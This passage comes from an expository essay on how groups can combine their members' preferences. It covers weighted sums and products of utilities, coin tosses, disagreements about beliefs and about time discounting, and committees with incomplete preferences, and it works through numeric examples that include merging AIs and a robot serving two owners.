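A member's weight also depends on the scale used to measure their utility. If we measured Hal's utility from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, his weight would have to fall from 0.3 to 0.03 to keep the group's ranking the same. So a larger weight for Gina does not, on its own, mean the group cares more about her.

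One way to choose the weights is to require impartiality. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that if two outcomes are equally good whenever they differ only in who has which level of well-being, the group can use the same utility scale for everyone and add without weights. But applying this condition requires knowing when Gina is as well off as Hal, and no one can learn that from their choices between lotteries. Harsanyi thought that rational and impartial people must act *as if* they could make such comparisons. In a separate argument, he imagined an observer with an equal chance of becoming any member of the group. This gives everyone equal weight, but the observer still has to compare being Gina with an apple to being Hal with a strawberry.

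Even when people's utilities are on a common scale, they may not measure well-being. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 units and another with none have about 3.2. The group prefers the equal outcome, although total well-being is the same in both. For this reason, Sen objected that the theorem does not by itself support classical utilitarianism, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree. The objection matters less for whether a group has one goal, because any fixed weighted sum of utilities would give it one.

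A group could avoid directly comparing its members' preferences by scoring each member's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, argues against using this kind of rescaling to choose a compromise, because the compromise can leave a member worse off than no deal would.

| Outcome | Gina | Hal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gina's plan | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
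| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Hal's plan | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No deal | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Open conflict | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is highest for Gina's plan, which gives Hal half of what he would get without a deal. He has no reason to join a group that uses these weights, even though the compromise would have suited both of them. Peitler avoids this result by excluding every outcome that leaves any member worse off than having no deal, but under his rule the weights change depending on which outcomes are feasible.

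Members still have a practical reason to agree on some weights. Suppose Gina and Hal run separate offices for their joint benefit. Her office gives up 2 units of her utility whenever doing so gains him 1, and his office gives up 2 units of his whenever doing so gains her 1. After one decision of each kind, both have lost 1 unit. Treutlein proves a general result of this kind for agents in distant parts of the universe who cooperate without being able to communicate. To reach an outcome that no change could improve for one agent without harming another, they must all maximise the same weighted sum. This argument is based on avoiding waste and doesn't assume that the group itself obeys the independence axiom. It doesn't determine which weights the members should choose, or what they should do when the sum is tied.

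### A cake and a coin

Ties are a serious problem when members' gains trade off at a constant rate. Suppose Gina and Hal share a cake, and each one's utility equals the fraction they get. If their weights are equal, every division has the same weighted sum. If Gina's weight is even slightly larger, the sum is highest when she gets the whole cake. Maximizing a weighted Nash product, like Nakamura's, instead divides the cake in proportion to the weights.

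| Weights for Gina and Hal | Weighted sum | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | Every division is tied | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 51 and 49 | Everything to Gina | 0.51 and 0.49 |
| 2 and 1 | Everything to Gina | 2/3 and 1/3 |

Neither Hal nor Gina will accept a lower weight than the other, so the weights must be equal. The group is then indifferent to how the cake is divided, and a tiny side benefit could decide the whole division. For example, if giving Hal all the cake saved washing a plate, the group would give it all to him.

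The result is less extreme if each extra slice matters less than the one before. If utility is the square root of a person's share, equal weights give half each, and weights of 2 and 1 give Gina 4/5 of the cake and Hal 1/5. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* defends a weighted sum as the goal of an AI that would act for all of humanity, and argues that intuitions about sharing goods don't necessarily apply to sharing utility. Someone who feels that a cake should be divided equally may just be noticing that the second half of a cake is worth less to a person than the first half.

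This explanation doesn't work for lotteries, because expected utility changes at a constant rate as the probabilities change. Suppose there is a single hat that Gina and Hal want equally, and the group can give it to her, give it to him or toss a coin for it. With equal weights, all three options have the same sum. Otherwise, the coin is worse than giving the hat to the member with more weight, so no weights make the group strictly prefer the coin.

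Mongin traces this criticism of Harsanyi to a 1967 paper by the economist Peter Diamond. Many people think tossing a coin is fairer than handing one person the prize, and therefore better. But suppose a group is indifferent between giving the hat to Gina and giving it to Hal. If we replace each option with a 50% chance of that option and a 50% chance of giving the hat to Hal, the first becomes a fair coin toss and the second still gives Hal the hat. The independence axiom requires the group to be indifferent between these too, so a group that strictly prefers the toss violates the axiom, even if both members satisfy it.

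The group could instead keep the axioms and give up unanimity. To see the difference, suppose Gina and Hal can each take 0.45 of a cake and waste the rest, give Gina the whole cake, or toss a coin for the whole cake. Each person's utility equals their share of the cake.

| What the group maximises | 0.45 each | Whole cake to Gina | Fair coin for the cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected utilities | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
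| Product of expected utilities | 0.2025 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Expected value of the product | 0.2025 | 0 | 0 |

The sum ranks the coin toss and the gift to Gina equally. The product of expected utilities ranks the toss higher, as Diamond's objection requires, but violates the independence axiom. The expected value of the product satisfies all four axioms. But it ranks 0.45 each above the coin toss, although both members would rather have an even chance of the whole cake. According to Harsanyi's theorem, every alternative to a weighted sum must in some cases either go against a preference that all members share or violate a lottery axiom.

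Peitler sides with the axioms and tries to explain why tossing a coin seems better. The members might care about the procedure, since losing a public toss can be easier to accept than seeing someone else simply chosen. A public toss is then better for the members, and even a weighted sum can favour it. To exclude this effect, Peitler asks us to imagine that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret. We may also like the coin because it is the obvious way to break a tie, or because it restrains a biased arbitrator. Neither reason requires the group to think the toss is better than both of its possible results.

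He adds that fairness might mean giving everyone's interests equal consideration, rather than giving everyone an equal chance. He cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases. But in most disputes one party presumably has the better case, whereas Diamond's objection concerns people with equal claims.

It is hard to say whether a secret coin toss is fairer than simply giving the good to one person. If it isn't, we can answer Diamond's objection by counting people's feelings about procedures as part of their utilities. If people are owed a real chance even when they never hear of it, the independence axiom is too strong for groups.

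### Two AIs that won't merge

The objection matters in practice when nobody can force the members to join. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two ways for corporations to cooperate. Corporations that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they can miss opportunities because each knows things that the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that managers act in the owners' interests. Dai suggested that two AIs might find merging much more attractive than corporations do, because they could build a third AI to pursue a combination of their goals.

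Two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) described a case in which this fails. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. Another has the same utility function for staples. They can't both succeed, and they could both fail by fighting a destructive war or by converting half the universe each.

Suppose a merged AI would have a 90% chance of success if it aimed for paperclips and an 89% chance if it aimed for staples. Suppose also that each of the original AIs would have a 30% chance of winning a war.

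| Arrangement | Chance for paperclips | Chance for staples | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 30% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Merger that maximises the sum | 90% | 0% | 0.9 |
| Fair coin, then the winner's goal | 45% | 44.5% | 0.895 |

The merged AI would always pursue paperclips, because that goal is slightly likelier to succeed. The staple AI would do better by fighting, so it refuses to merge. Both AIs prefer the coin toss to war, but an AI that maximises the sum would not toss the coin. Giving staples a higher weight doesn't help, because once the weight is high enough to change its choice, the merged AI always pursues staples, and the paperclip AI refuses to merge.

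Dai says that each AI should insist on a chance of success close to 50%. With the numbers above, they might accept less, because any coin that picks paperclips with a probability between about 34% and 66% leaves both better off than a war would. A stronger AI could demand better odds, just as a bargainer with a better default demands a larger share.

Adding goals is easier to accept before the members know whose goal the sum will favour. Dai's argument assumes that the AIs know the chances of success before they merge. Suppose they don't, and a later survey will show that one goal has a 90% chance of success and the other 60%, with each AI equally likely to have the goal with the better chance. If they agree in advance to pursue the likelier goal, each has a 45% chance of success. If they toss a fair coin and ignore the survey, each has only 37.5%, so both prefer the merger that maximises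 the sum.

### A couple's second choice

Some theorists conclude that a group should multiply its members' expected utilities rather than add them. They call this *geometric rationality*, because the product ranks options the same way as the geometric mean. The approach respects unanimity and gives a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, but it violates the independence axiom, which its defenders regard as reasonable.

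The main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are choosing a city to live in for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job offer in California, which he would love and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They think the chance of an offer is 80%, and they have to decide what to do if it doesn't come.

Suppose Bob values Atlanta at 0.2, Boston at 0.6 and California at 1, while Alice values them at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. For each of them, 0 is the value of the couple failing to agree.

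| Plan | Bob | Alice | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| Boston | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.84 | 0.26 | 1.10 | 0.218 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.92 | 0.20 | 1.12 | 0.184 |

If there is no chance of California, the product is higher for Boston. If there is an 80% chance of California, the product is higher with Atlanta as the alternative. Adding the same chance of the same third outcome to both options has reversed the couple's ranking of the two cities, which violates the independence axiom. With these numbers, the ranking reverses once the chance of California exceeds 1 in 12.

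The couple can explain the reversal. Bob already has an excellent chance of getting what he most wants, so it seems fair for Alice to have her way if he misses out. The equal-weight sum picks Boston in both situations, which leaves Alice with 0.2, her lowest utility, whether or not the offer comes. Whatever the weights, the chance of California adds the same amount to both plans, so it can't affect the comparison.

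Suppose the couple could also toss a weighted coin to choose between the two cities. Without California, the product would be higher for a 5/12 chance of Atlanta than for moving to either city for certain. With an 80% chance of California, the product would be highest if the alternative were Atlanta for certain. So allowing a coin doesn't remove the violation.

Once the offer has failed to arrive, only two cities remain, and the product is higher for Boston. The couple might then pay a fee to change their plan to Boston, although they could earlier have chosen it as the alternative for free. Defenders of geometric rationality reply that the couple should decline and move to Atlanta as agreed, because a fair plan takes account of what might have happened, including the likely future in which Bob would have moved to California.

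### Keeping the axioms

Several methods can accommodate these cases without giving up the independence axiom. The simplest, for Dai's AIs, is to toss the coin before merging. Both AIs give up their resources, toss a coin they both trust to pick a goal, and build a successor that pursues only that goal. The successor satisfies all the axioms, and both AIs prefer this arrangement to war.

This solves Dai's problem if the agreement is binding. The losing AI gains nothing by honouring the result, so the AIs need some way to stop it from backing out after the toss. Even then, the original pair doesn't have a single utility function, because the pair, treated as one agent, strictly preferred a lottery to both of its possible results. It is simpler to describe the pair as two agents who accepted a gamble over whose goal would survive.

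A successor with only one member's goal will also ignore ways to help the loser that would take little from the winner. If Gina wins a coin toss for control of the group, the successor won't give up a crumb of her cake to save Hal's house. The members could instead toss for whose goal gets the larger weight, such as 0.99 against 0.01. The successor would then maximise a weighted sum of their goals and take such opportunities, while each member would still have an even chance of being favoured.

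Another response is to treat the history as part of each outcome. "Atlanta, after Bob had a good chance of California" could count as a different outcome from "Atlanta, when California was never possible". The couple could then prefer the first to Boston and Boston to the second without reversing their ranking of any two outcomes.

The description of an outcome must include the probabilities of things that didn't happen, not only the fact that the offer failed to arrive. The couple would choose Boston as their alternative if the chance of an offer had been 5%, and Atlanta if it had been 80%. This makes the independence axiom hard to apply, because mixing an outcome into a new lottery changes the probabilities in its description.

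Redescription can restore independence but violate unanimity, which Harsanyi's theorem also assumes. Suppose that Alice and Bob each care only about where they live. Each is then indifferent between the two versions of Atlanta, and between the two versions of Boston. If the couple, as a group, ranks Atlanta above Boston after one history and below it after the other, it must distinguish between outcomes that neither member distinguishes, which violates unanimity.

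Redescription works better if the members care about the history themselves. Suppose the couple have promised Alice Atlanta, and breaking the promise would upset her enough to lower Boston's value to her from 0.2 to 0.05. Boston's sum is then 0.65, below Atlanta's 0.7, so a couple who maximise the equal-weight sum would keep the promise. But they wouldn't have made the promise, because the plan with Boston as the alternative had the higher sum. Alice's feelings can explain why the couple keep to a fair plan but not, in this example, why they chose it.

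Compensation is a more direct solution. Moving to Boston instead of Atlanta raises Bob's utility by 0.4 and lowers Alice's by 0.3. Suppose Bob can compensate Alice, perhaps by giving up his share of their savings, in a way that lowers his utility by 0.35 and raises hers by 0.35. Boston with this compensation gives Bob 0.25 and Alice 0.55, so both do better than in Atlanta. Even after the offer has fallen through, keeping to the original plan would forgo a Pareto improvement.

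If the couple can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, they should choose the city with the highest total utility at that rate and use transfers to share the gains. The product rule then gives the same result, and adding California as an option no longer changes the city, only the size of the transfer. The transfer rate also determines the weights that Harsanyi's theorem does not specify.

Compensation works only if the members have something suitable to transfer. Bob can give up at most 0.4, and Alice needs at least 0.3, so compensation fails if less than three-quarters of what he gives up reaches her. Defenders of geometric rationality chose a lifelong decision for their example partly because it would be hard to compensate someone for it. In Dai's case, compensation is impossible because the staple AI values nothing except reaching 60%.

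Some critics accept that the couple may want to multiply their utilities but deny that the result is a preference. They would call it a decision procedure, a compromise between two people with different interests, and reserve "preference" for rankings that satisfy the axioms. They can then avoid concluding that the independence axiom is wrong about rational preference in general. The distinction also discourages people from assuming that a group reasons as one person does.

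This is a weak argument for adding utilities, though. The couple still have to choose a procedure, and calling their rule something else doesn't make it unfair or wasteful. The product also gives them a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, which a majority vote can't guarantee. If violating the independence axiom showed that someone had no preferences, many of the people who give the usual answers to Allais's questions would have none either.

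### Fairness that leaves everyone worse off

A more damaging objection concerns sequences of decisions. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, raises it against a moral view that gives extra weight to people with worse expectations. His result applies to any such rule that adds up a strictly concave function of people's expected well-being, meaning a function that rises more and more slowly. It therefore also applies to the product rule, because the logarithm is strictly concave and adding logarithms ranks options the same way as multiplying the original numbers.

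Suppose Gina and Hal are business partners. A coin toss, which they can't influence, will determine which of two decisions they face.

| Coin | Equal option | Unequal option |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 10 each | 17 for Gina, 5 for Hal |
| Tails | 10 each | 5 for Gina, 17 for Hal |

If the partners wait for the toss and then maximise the product of their utilities, they choose the equal option whoever wins the toss, because 10 × 10 = 100 and 17 × 5 = 85. Each then gets 10. If they always chose the unequal option, each would have an even chance of 17 or 5, for an expected utility of 11. Before the toss, both would therefore prefer to commit to the unequal option, which they would reject afterwards by maximising the product. Maximising the equal-weight sum avoids this conflict, because the unequal option totals 22 and the equal option 20 either way.

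The product rule respects unanimity in each separate decision but not across the whole sequence. Rules that judge fairness by final results can also choose options that make everyone worse off in expectation, so this weakens one of the product rule's main advantages over them.

Defenders can answer, as they did for the couple's move, that the partners should choose a plan before the toss and then stick to it. Judged before the toss, the plan of always choosing the unequal option has a product of 11 × 11 = 121, against 100 for the equal one, so it ranks higher under the rule. Gustafsson calls this the "resolute" version of the rule and accepts that it avoids the problem in this example.

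Gustafsson thinks the rule's drawbacks are too serious. After heads, the partners must choose 17 and 5 over 10 each, even though no uncertainty remains and the choice favours the partner who is already better off. Someone who cares about the worse off would find that hard to justify. The recommendation also depends on when the plan begins. If Gina and Hal had become partners after the toss, the same rule would have required them to take 10 each from the same options. Gustafsson sees no principled starting point. Starting at the beginning of time would mean asking what each person could expect before it was settled whether they would ever exist.

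This last difficulty is worse for a moral theory than for a group. A firm's natural starting point is the agreement its partners signed, and they may have signed it because it gave each of them good prospects. But a firm can outlast its founders. If Hal retires after heads and someone else takes his place, the new partner gets the 5 without having had a chance of the 17.

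## What if members disagree about the facts or about the future?

Harsanyi's case for adding utilities assumes that the members agree on every probability. Suppose instead that Gina and Hal run a café together, and she puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 80% while he puts it at 20%. One person deciding alone would combine a probability for rain with a utility function, which is harder for the pair to do.

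### Whose probability does the group use?

Suppose Gina and Hal could each win a bottle of wine, and neither cares whether the other wins. Gina's bottle could be awarded to her if it rains, or through a raffle that gives her an 80% chance of winning. Hal gets nothing in either case. Gina thinks rain is 80% likely, so she is indifferent between the two options, and Hal is indifferent because he has nothing at stake. By unanimity, the group is indifferent too. If the group cares at all about Gina's wine, its probability of rain must therefore be 80%.

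The same reasoning about Hal's bottle gives a probability of 0.2. The group can't hold both probabilities, so it can care about only one of the bottles.

Hylland and Zeckhauser prove a general result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (1979). They assume that the group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its utilities only on the members' utilities. They also assume that the group adopts any probability that all its members share, and that it never picks an option when every member prefers another. The only rules that meet these conditions take the group's probabilities from a single member.

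Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) starts from one fixed set of members' preferences, as Harsanyi did. If the group must share every strict preference that all its members share, one member dictates its ranking. If it must also side with any member who has a preference while the others are indifferent, no group ranking can meet both requirements. These results hold only if the members differ enough in both their probabilities and their utilities. If Gina and Hal wanted exactly the same things and disagreed only about the weather, they could average their probabilities without violating any of the conditions.

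### Agreeing for opposite reasons

One way out is to question unanimity. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, although either can back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, so his expected utility from fighting is

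0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1,

and both prefer to fight. But their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins. Each man needs a chance of more than 5/6 to make the duel worthwhile, and they can't both have one.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses the term *spurious unanimity* for cases where people agree on what to do but not on why. He argues that such agreement does not bind the group. Both gentlemen prefer the duel only because their opposite beliefs offset their opposite wishes. Mongin treats separately the democratic principle that a group should carry out what its members unanimously decide. He thinks conflicting reasons probably create a difficulty for that principle too, but not a fatal one. Gilboa and colleagues don't claim that anyone should stop the duel, only that the gentlemen's agreement is not a reason for society to favour it.

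They therefore apply unanimity only to options whose probabilities the members agree on, such as bets on a fair coin. They prove that a group meets this weaker condition if and only if its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Further conditions are needed to make all the weights positive. With equal weights, Gina and Hal's group would put the chance of rain at 0.5. It would then rather give Gina a raffle ticket with a 60% chance of winning a bottle than promise her a bottle if it rains, although she prefers the bet on rain and Hal doesn't mind which she gets.

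Even the condition of Gilboa and colleagues may bind the group in too many cases. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) imagines a group whose members all want Britain to stay in the European Union because they expect leaving to harm the economy. Some believe the government's advisers predicted harm and were telling the truth, while others believe the advisers denied it and were mistaken. The condition applies because the members agree on the probability of harm, even though they reached that probability from contradictory beliefs. Dietrich's own condition binds the group only when its members agree on the probability of everything.

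### Weights that follow the forecasts

A judge could reasonably ignore an agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs. A business partner who can walk away may be less willing to let the group ignore it, because each partner expects to gain from the agreement. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, keep unanimity in full, with each member judging plans by their own beliefs. They worry, among other things, that two countries that can't agree on how a jointly owned AI system should behave might race to build separate ones.

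In their example, a robot will divide a cake between its two owners, whom we can call Gina and Hal. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake and 20 from half. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Gina is 90% sure it will be red and Hal is 90% sure it will be green.

| Plan | Gina's expected utility, by her beliefs | Hal's expected utility, by his beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 |
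| Whole cake to Gina if red, to Hal if green | 27 | 27 |

Both owners prefer the plan that depends on the colour, but a robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights can't carry it out. Once the robot has seen the cake, the colour has no effect on either owner's utility, so the robot has no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one. It splits the cake every time unless one owner has at least twice the other's weight.

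Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derived the rule that an efficient plan must follow. Before anyone has observed anything, an efficient plan maximises a weighted sum of Gina's expected utility, by her beliefs, and Hal's, by his. Each expected utility is an average over everything the machine might observe, weighted by that member's probabilities. So if the machine observes o, it should maximise

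w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁(u₁ | o) + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂(u₂ | o),

where w₁ is Gina's starting weight, P₁(o) is the probability she gave to o in advance, and E₁(u₁ | o) is the utility she would expect after observing o. The other three terms are Hal's. The machine uses each member's own beliefs to judge what is good for that member, and it multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member gave to what happened.

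Suppose Gina and Hal start with equal weights. She gives rain a probability of 0.8 each day and he gives it 0.2, and both think each day's weather is independent of every other day's.

| Weather so far | Gina's probability for it | Hal's probability for it | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rainy day | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 to 1 |
| Two rainy days | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 to 1 |
| One rainy day, then one dry day | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 to 1 |

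This rule avoids the impossibility results because it doesn't give the group a single probability of rain. The rule uses a probability of 0.8 when Gina's wine is at stake and 0.2 when Hal's is. It also accepts spurious unanimity, so a machine following it on behalf of the two gentlemen would arrange their duel.

The rule assumes that each member knows the other's forecast and still sees no reason to change their own. If Hal took Gina's confidence as evidence of rain, their forecasts would move closer together and the weights would shift less. The shift affects everything the group decides, so if Gina is right about the weather, she also gains influence over the menu and the wages.

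### One plan with changing priorities

In one sense, a group that follows Critch's rule is coherent. Critch and Russell prove that it behaves like a single agent who thinks a hidden coin toss has decided between two possibilities. Either the world works as Gina believes and only her utility counts, or it works as Hal believes and only his counts. Each rainy day is evidence for the first possibility. The agent updates its probabilities as any individual would and has no reason to abandon its original plan.

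But the group's choices don't fit a fixed ranking of who gets what. The group might split a cake before a wet week and give all of an identical cake to Gina afterwards. As with the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, describing the outcomes more fully, here by including the weather, would restore consistency. To predict the group's choices, an observer would then have to know the members' starting weights, their forecasts and everything the group has observed since.

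This group is better described as having one plan than as having one goal. After five rainy days the weights are 1,024 to 1 in Gina's favor, and someone who met the group then would think it worked for her. Hal agreed to this because he expected dry weather. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the arrangement depends on the members still being willing to uphold it once they know who won the bet.

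### Beliefs that the group can update

Dietrich takes the opposite approach and asks whether a group can have beliefs of its own and revise them as a rational individual would. He changes the duel so that the second gentleman's utility from losing is 0, and leaves the other utilities unchanged. Averaging the two men's utilities gives the group 0.5 when the first man wins and −2 when the second does. The men assign these probabilities.

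| Possibility | First gentleman | Second gentleman | Who would win |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first is stronger | 0.85 | 0.15 | The first |
| The second is stronger | 0.05 | 0.15 | The second |
| The second has a better weapon | 0.10 | 0.70 | The second |

Both men now learn that the second does not have a better weapon. The group could average their original probabilities and then update the average, or it could wait for each man to update and then average their new probabilities. A rational group should get the same result either way.

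| Type of average | Average first, then update | Update first, then average |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.83 for the first man, duel worth 0.08 | 0.72 for the first man, duel worth −0.19 |
| Geometric | 0.80 for the first man, duel worth 0.01 | 0.80 for the first man, duel worth 0.01 |

With arithmetic averages, the group favours the duel if it forms its opinion before the news and opposes the duel if it waits for the news. Someone who could delay the news might control the decision.

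The difference comes from how people rescale their probabilities. After ruling out the better weapon, the first man divides his remaining probabilities by 0.9 and the second divides his by 0.3, so that each set adds up to 1. The second man's probabilities grow much more, so he has more influence on the new arithmetic average. A geometric average raises each member's probability for a possibility to a power, with the powers adding up to 1, and then multiplies the results. Rescaling the members' probabilities changes this product by the same factor for every remaining possibility, and the factor cancels out when the group makes its own probabilities add up to 1.

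A group can have a utility function that is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and probabilities that are a weighted geometric average of theirs. Dietrich proves that, with at least three possibilities, only rules of this kind update correctly, change smoothly with the members' opinions and follow unanimity when the members agree on every probability. The two sets of weights can differ, so a group could defer to a meteorologist about rain while counting everyone's goals equally.

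An arithmetic average would also update correctly if its weights shifted as Critch's do. The first gentleman gave the news a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.3, so equal weights would become 3 to 1. The new average would be 3/4 × 0.94 + 1/4 × 0.5, or 0.83, the same as the result of averaging before updating. Dietrich's framework excludes this method because his rules depend only on members' current opinions and utilities, not on their past predictions.

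The geometric average also has drawbacks. If any member whose beliefs have weight considers something impossible, the group does too, however confident the others are. The result also depends on how finely the group divides the possibilities. Merging the two possibilities in which the second gentleman wins changes the group's original probability for the first gentleman from 0.504 to 0.5, while an arithmetic average would stay the same. Dietrich replies that people's own probabilities also tend to shift when someone points out finer distinctions, so arithmetic averages aren't stable in practice either.

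A group that follows Dietrich's rule has goals that news can't change, which is closer to what people usually mean by a direction. But before the news arrives, the group prefers no duel even though both its members want to fight. Critch's group never overrules its members in this way, but it has to let news change the balance between their goals.

### Patient and impatient members

Members can also agree on all the facts and still disagree about how long to wait. Economists measure patience with a *discount factor*. Someone with a factor of 0.9 values a benefit one period away at 0.9 of what it would be worth now, a benefit two periods away at 0.81, and so on. Such a person never reverses a choice just because time has passed. If they prefer 13 tomorrow to 10 today, they also prefer 13 in eleven days to 10 in ten.

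Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, consider groups that share a stream of benefits, as a household shares its budget. They prove that, if the members have different discount factors, any group utility function that respects unanimity and avoids such reversals must follow a single member. (The theorem also assumes that the function is smooth.)

Suppose Gina's factor is 0.5 and Hal's is 0.9, and the group adds up their utilities with equal weights.

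| When the choice falls | Value of 10 then | Value of 13 a period later | Group's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 × (1 + 1) = 20 | 13 × (0.5 + 0.9) = 18.2 | 10 |
| Ten periods from now | 10 × (0.5¹⁰ + 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 3.50 | 13 × (0.5¹¹ + 0.9¹¹) ≈ 4.09 | 13 |

Gina would always take the 10, and Hal would always wait for the 13. The group takes the 10 today but plans to wait when it faces the same choice in ten periods. If it still uses equal weights then, it will take the 10 instead of waiting.

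This happens because Gina hardly cares about anything ten periods away. Judged from today, she would lose about 0.003 by waiting and Hal would gain about 0.59, so his preference decides the plan. Jackson and Yariv show that every weighted sum has this *present bias* when at least two members with different discount factors have positive weight and all the members value benefits within each period in the same way. If a large population had discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, a benefit t periods away would count in the sum for 1/(1 + t) as much as the same benefit now. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting and often use it to explain why individuals put things off.

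The pair might try to avoid reversals by adopting an average factor of 0.7. But suppose someone offers them 47 now and 100 in two periods, in return for 140 next period.

| Discount factor | Value of the offer |
|---|---|
| Gina's, 0.5 | 47 − 70 + 25 = 2 |
| Hal's, 0.9 | 47 − 126 + 81 = 2 |
| The group's, 0.7 | 47 − 98 + 49 = −2 |

Both members want to accept, but the group refuses. A similar offer exists for every factor between 0.5 and 0.9. A factor above 0.9 would make the group accept delays that both members reject, and one below 0.5 would make it refuse delays that both want.

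Voting doesn't help, even though discount factors can be ordered along a line, like the hotel prices in Black's example. Jackson and Yariv describe three voters, with discount factors of 0, 1/2 and 1, choosing between a steady income and two ways of changing it over three periods.

| Change in income over three periods | Voter with factor 0 | Voter with factor 1/2 | Voter with factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
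| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, −6, +6 | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| +2, −6, +3 | +2 | −0.25 | −1 |

A majority prefers the +1, −6, +6 plan to no change, and a majority prefers the +2, −6, +3 plan to the +1, −6, +6 plan. But a majority also prefers no change to the +2, −6, +3 plan, so the group has no consistent ranking. The voter with the middle factor loses at least one of these votes.

### Keeping the weights of the first day

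Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that a group can avoid reversals without a dictator. Jackson and Yariv implicitly assume that the group judges the future in the same way at every date, for example by giving its members equal weights again each morning. If the group instead keeps judging plans from the standpoint of the first day, its original plan remains the best one.

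In practice, this means that a member's weight at date t must be proportional to

starting weight × (discount factor)ᵗ.

By the tenth period, Gina's weight has been multiplied by 0.5¹⁰ and Hal's by 0.9¹⁰, so he has about 357 times as much influence as she does. When the choice between 10 and 13 arrives, the group waits for the 13, as planned.

The weights change here for much the same mathematical reason as under Critch's rule. Jackson and Yariv note that periods of time correspond to possible states of the world, and discount factors to probabilities. Hal could accept Critch's rule because he expected to win the bet on the weather, whereas Gina can predict from the start that she will lose almost all her influence. She accepts because, on the first day, she cares very little about the tenth period. When it arrives, she will care about it as much as she once cared about the first day, but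 she will have less than 0.3% of the total weight.

This can still be fair. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly while Bertha saves. If a planner returned after ten years and considered only the future, she would give Ada some of Bertha's savings to make their holdings equal again. Most people would object that Ada has already had her share. A planner who keeps the weights from the first day takes account of what each twin has enjoyed since then.

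The evidence on how groups handle this is limited. Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, asked participants to choose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three-quarters of the participants showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were time consistent by the study's definition. Millner and Heal object that nobody had to return to an earlier decision after time had passed. The experiment showed that participants ranked near and distant options differently, but not whether they would have kept to a plan. Millner and Heal also cite a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, in which a single shared discount factor fitted the data badly and weights that shift over time fitted much better. This supports the idea that couples remember what each partner has already had, although a model with separate discount factors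 is more flexible and so can fit any data more easily.

Unlike a couple, a country changes members over time. In another of Millner and Heal's examples, a nation discovers an oil field large enough to last for generations, and its living citizens decide each period how much to extract. Some care a great deal about future generations and others care little. Millner and Heal think each generation is likely to weigh its own members' opinions afresh, since past and future citizens have no vote. The country could therefore repeatedly plan to leave more oil in the ground later, then change the plan when the time came.

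## Can a group avoid exploitation without having a single goal?

Adding, multiplying and averaging all let a group rank any two options. A group could instead leave some pairs unranked and act only when nobody objects. Its preferences would then be incomplete, and the gaps might seem as easy to exploit as the cyclic preferences behind a money pump.

### A committee that keeps its pizza

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee that orders one pizza and changes the order only if every member agrees. Suppose Gina cares only about pepperoni and Hal only about mushrooms. The committee prefers one pizza to another exactly when at least one of them likes it more and neither likes it less.

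```
             both
            /    \
    pepperoni    mushroom
            \    /
             plain
```

Gina vetoes trading a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, and Hal vetoes the reverse trade, so the committee keeps whichever of the two it has.

Nobody can run a money pump on this committee. Every change it makes helps at least one of its two members and harms neither, so the sum of their utilities rises each time. A series of changes therefore can't bring the committee back to where it started, as a money pump requires.

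The committee's choices don't come from a utility function over pizzas, though. Suppose both members also like extra cheese, but care about it less than their favourite topping. The committee then prefers pepperoni with extra cheese to ordinary pepperoni, but it won't swap a mushroom pizza for either of them, or either of them for a mushroom pizza. If these refusals meant equal utility, mushroom would have the same utility as both pepperoni pizzas, which is impossible because the committee prefers one of those to the other.

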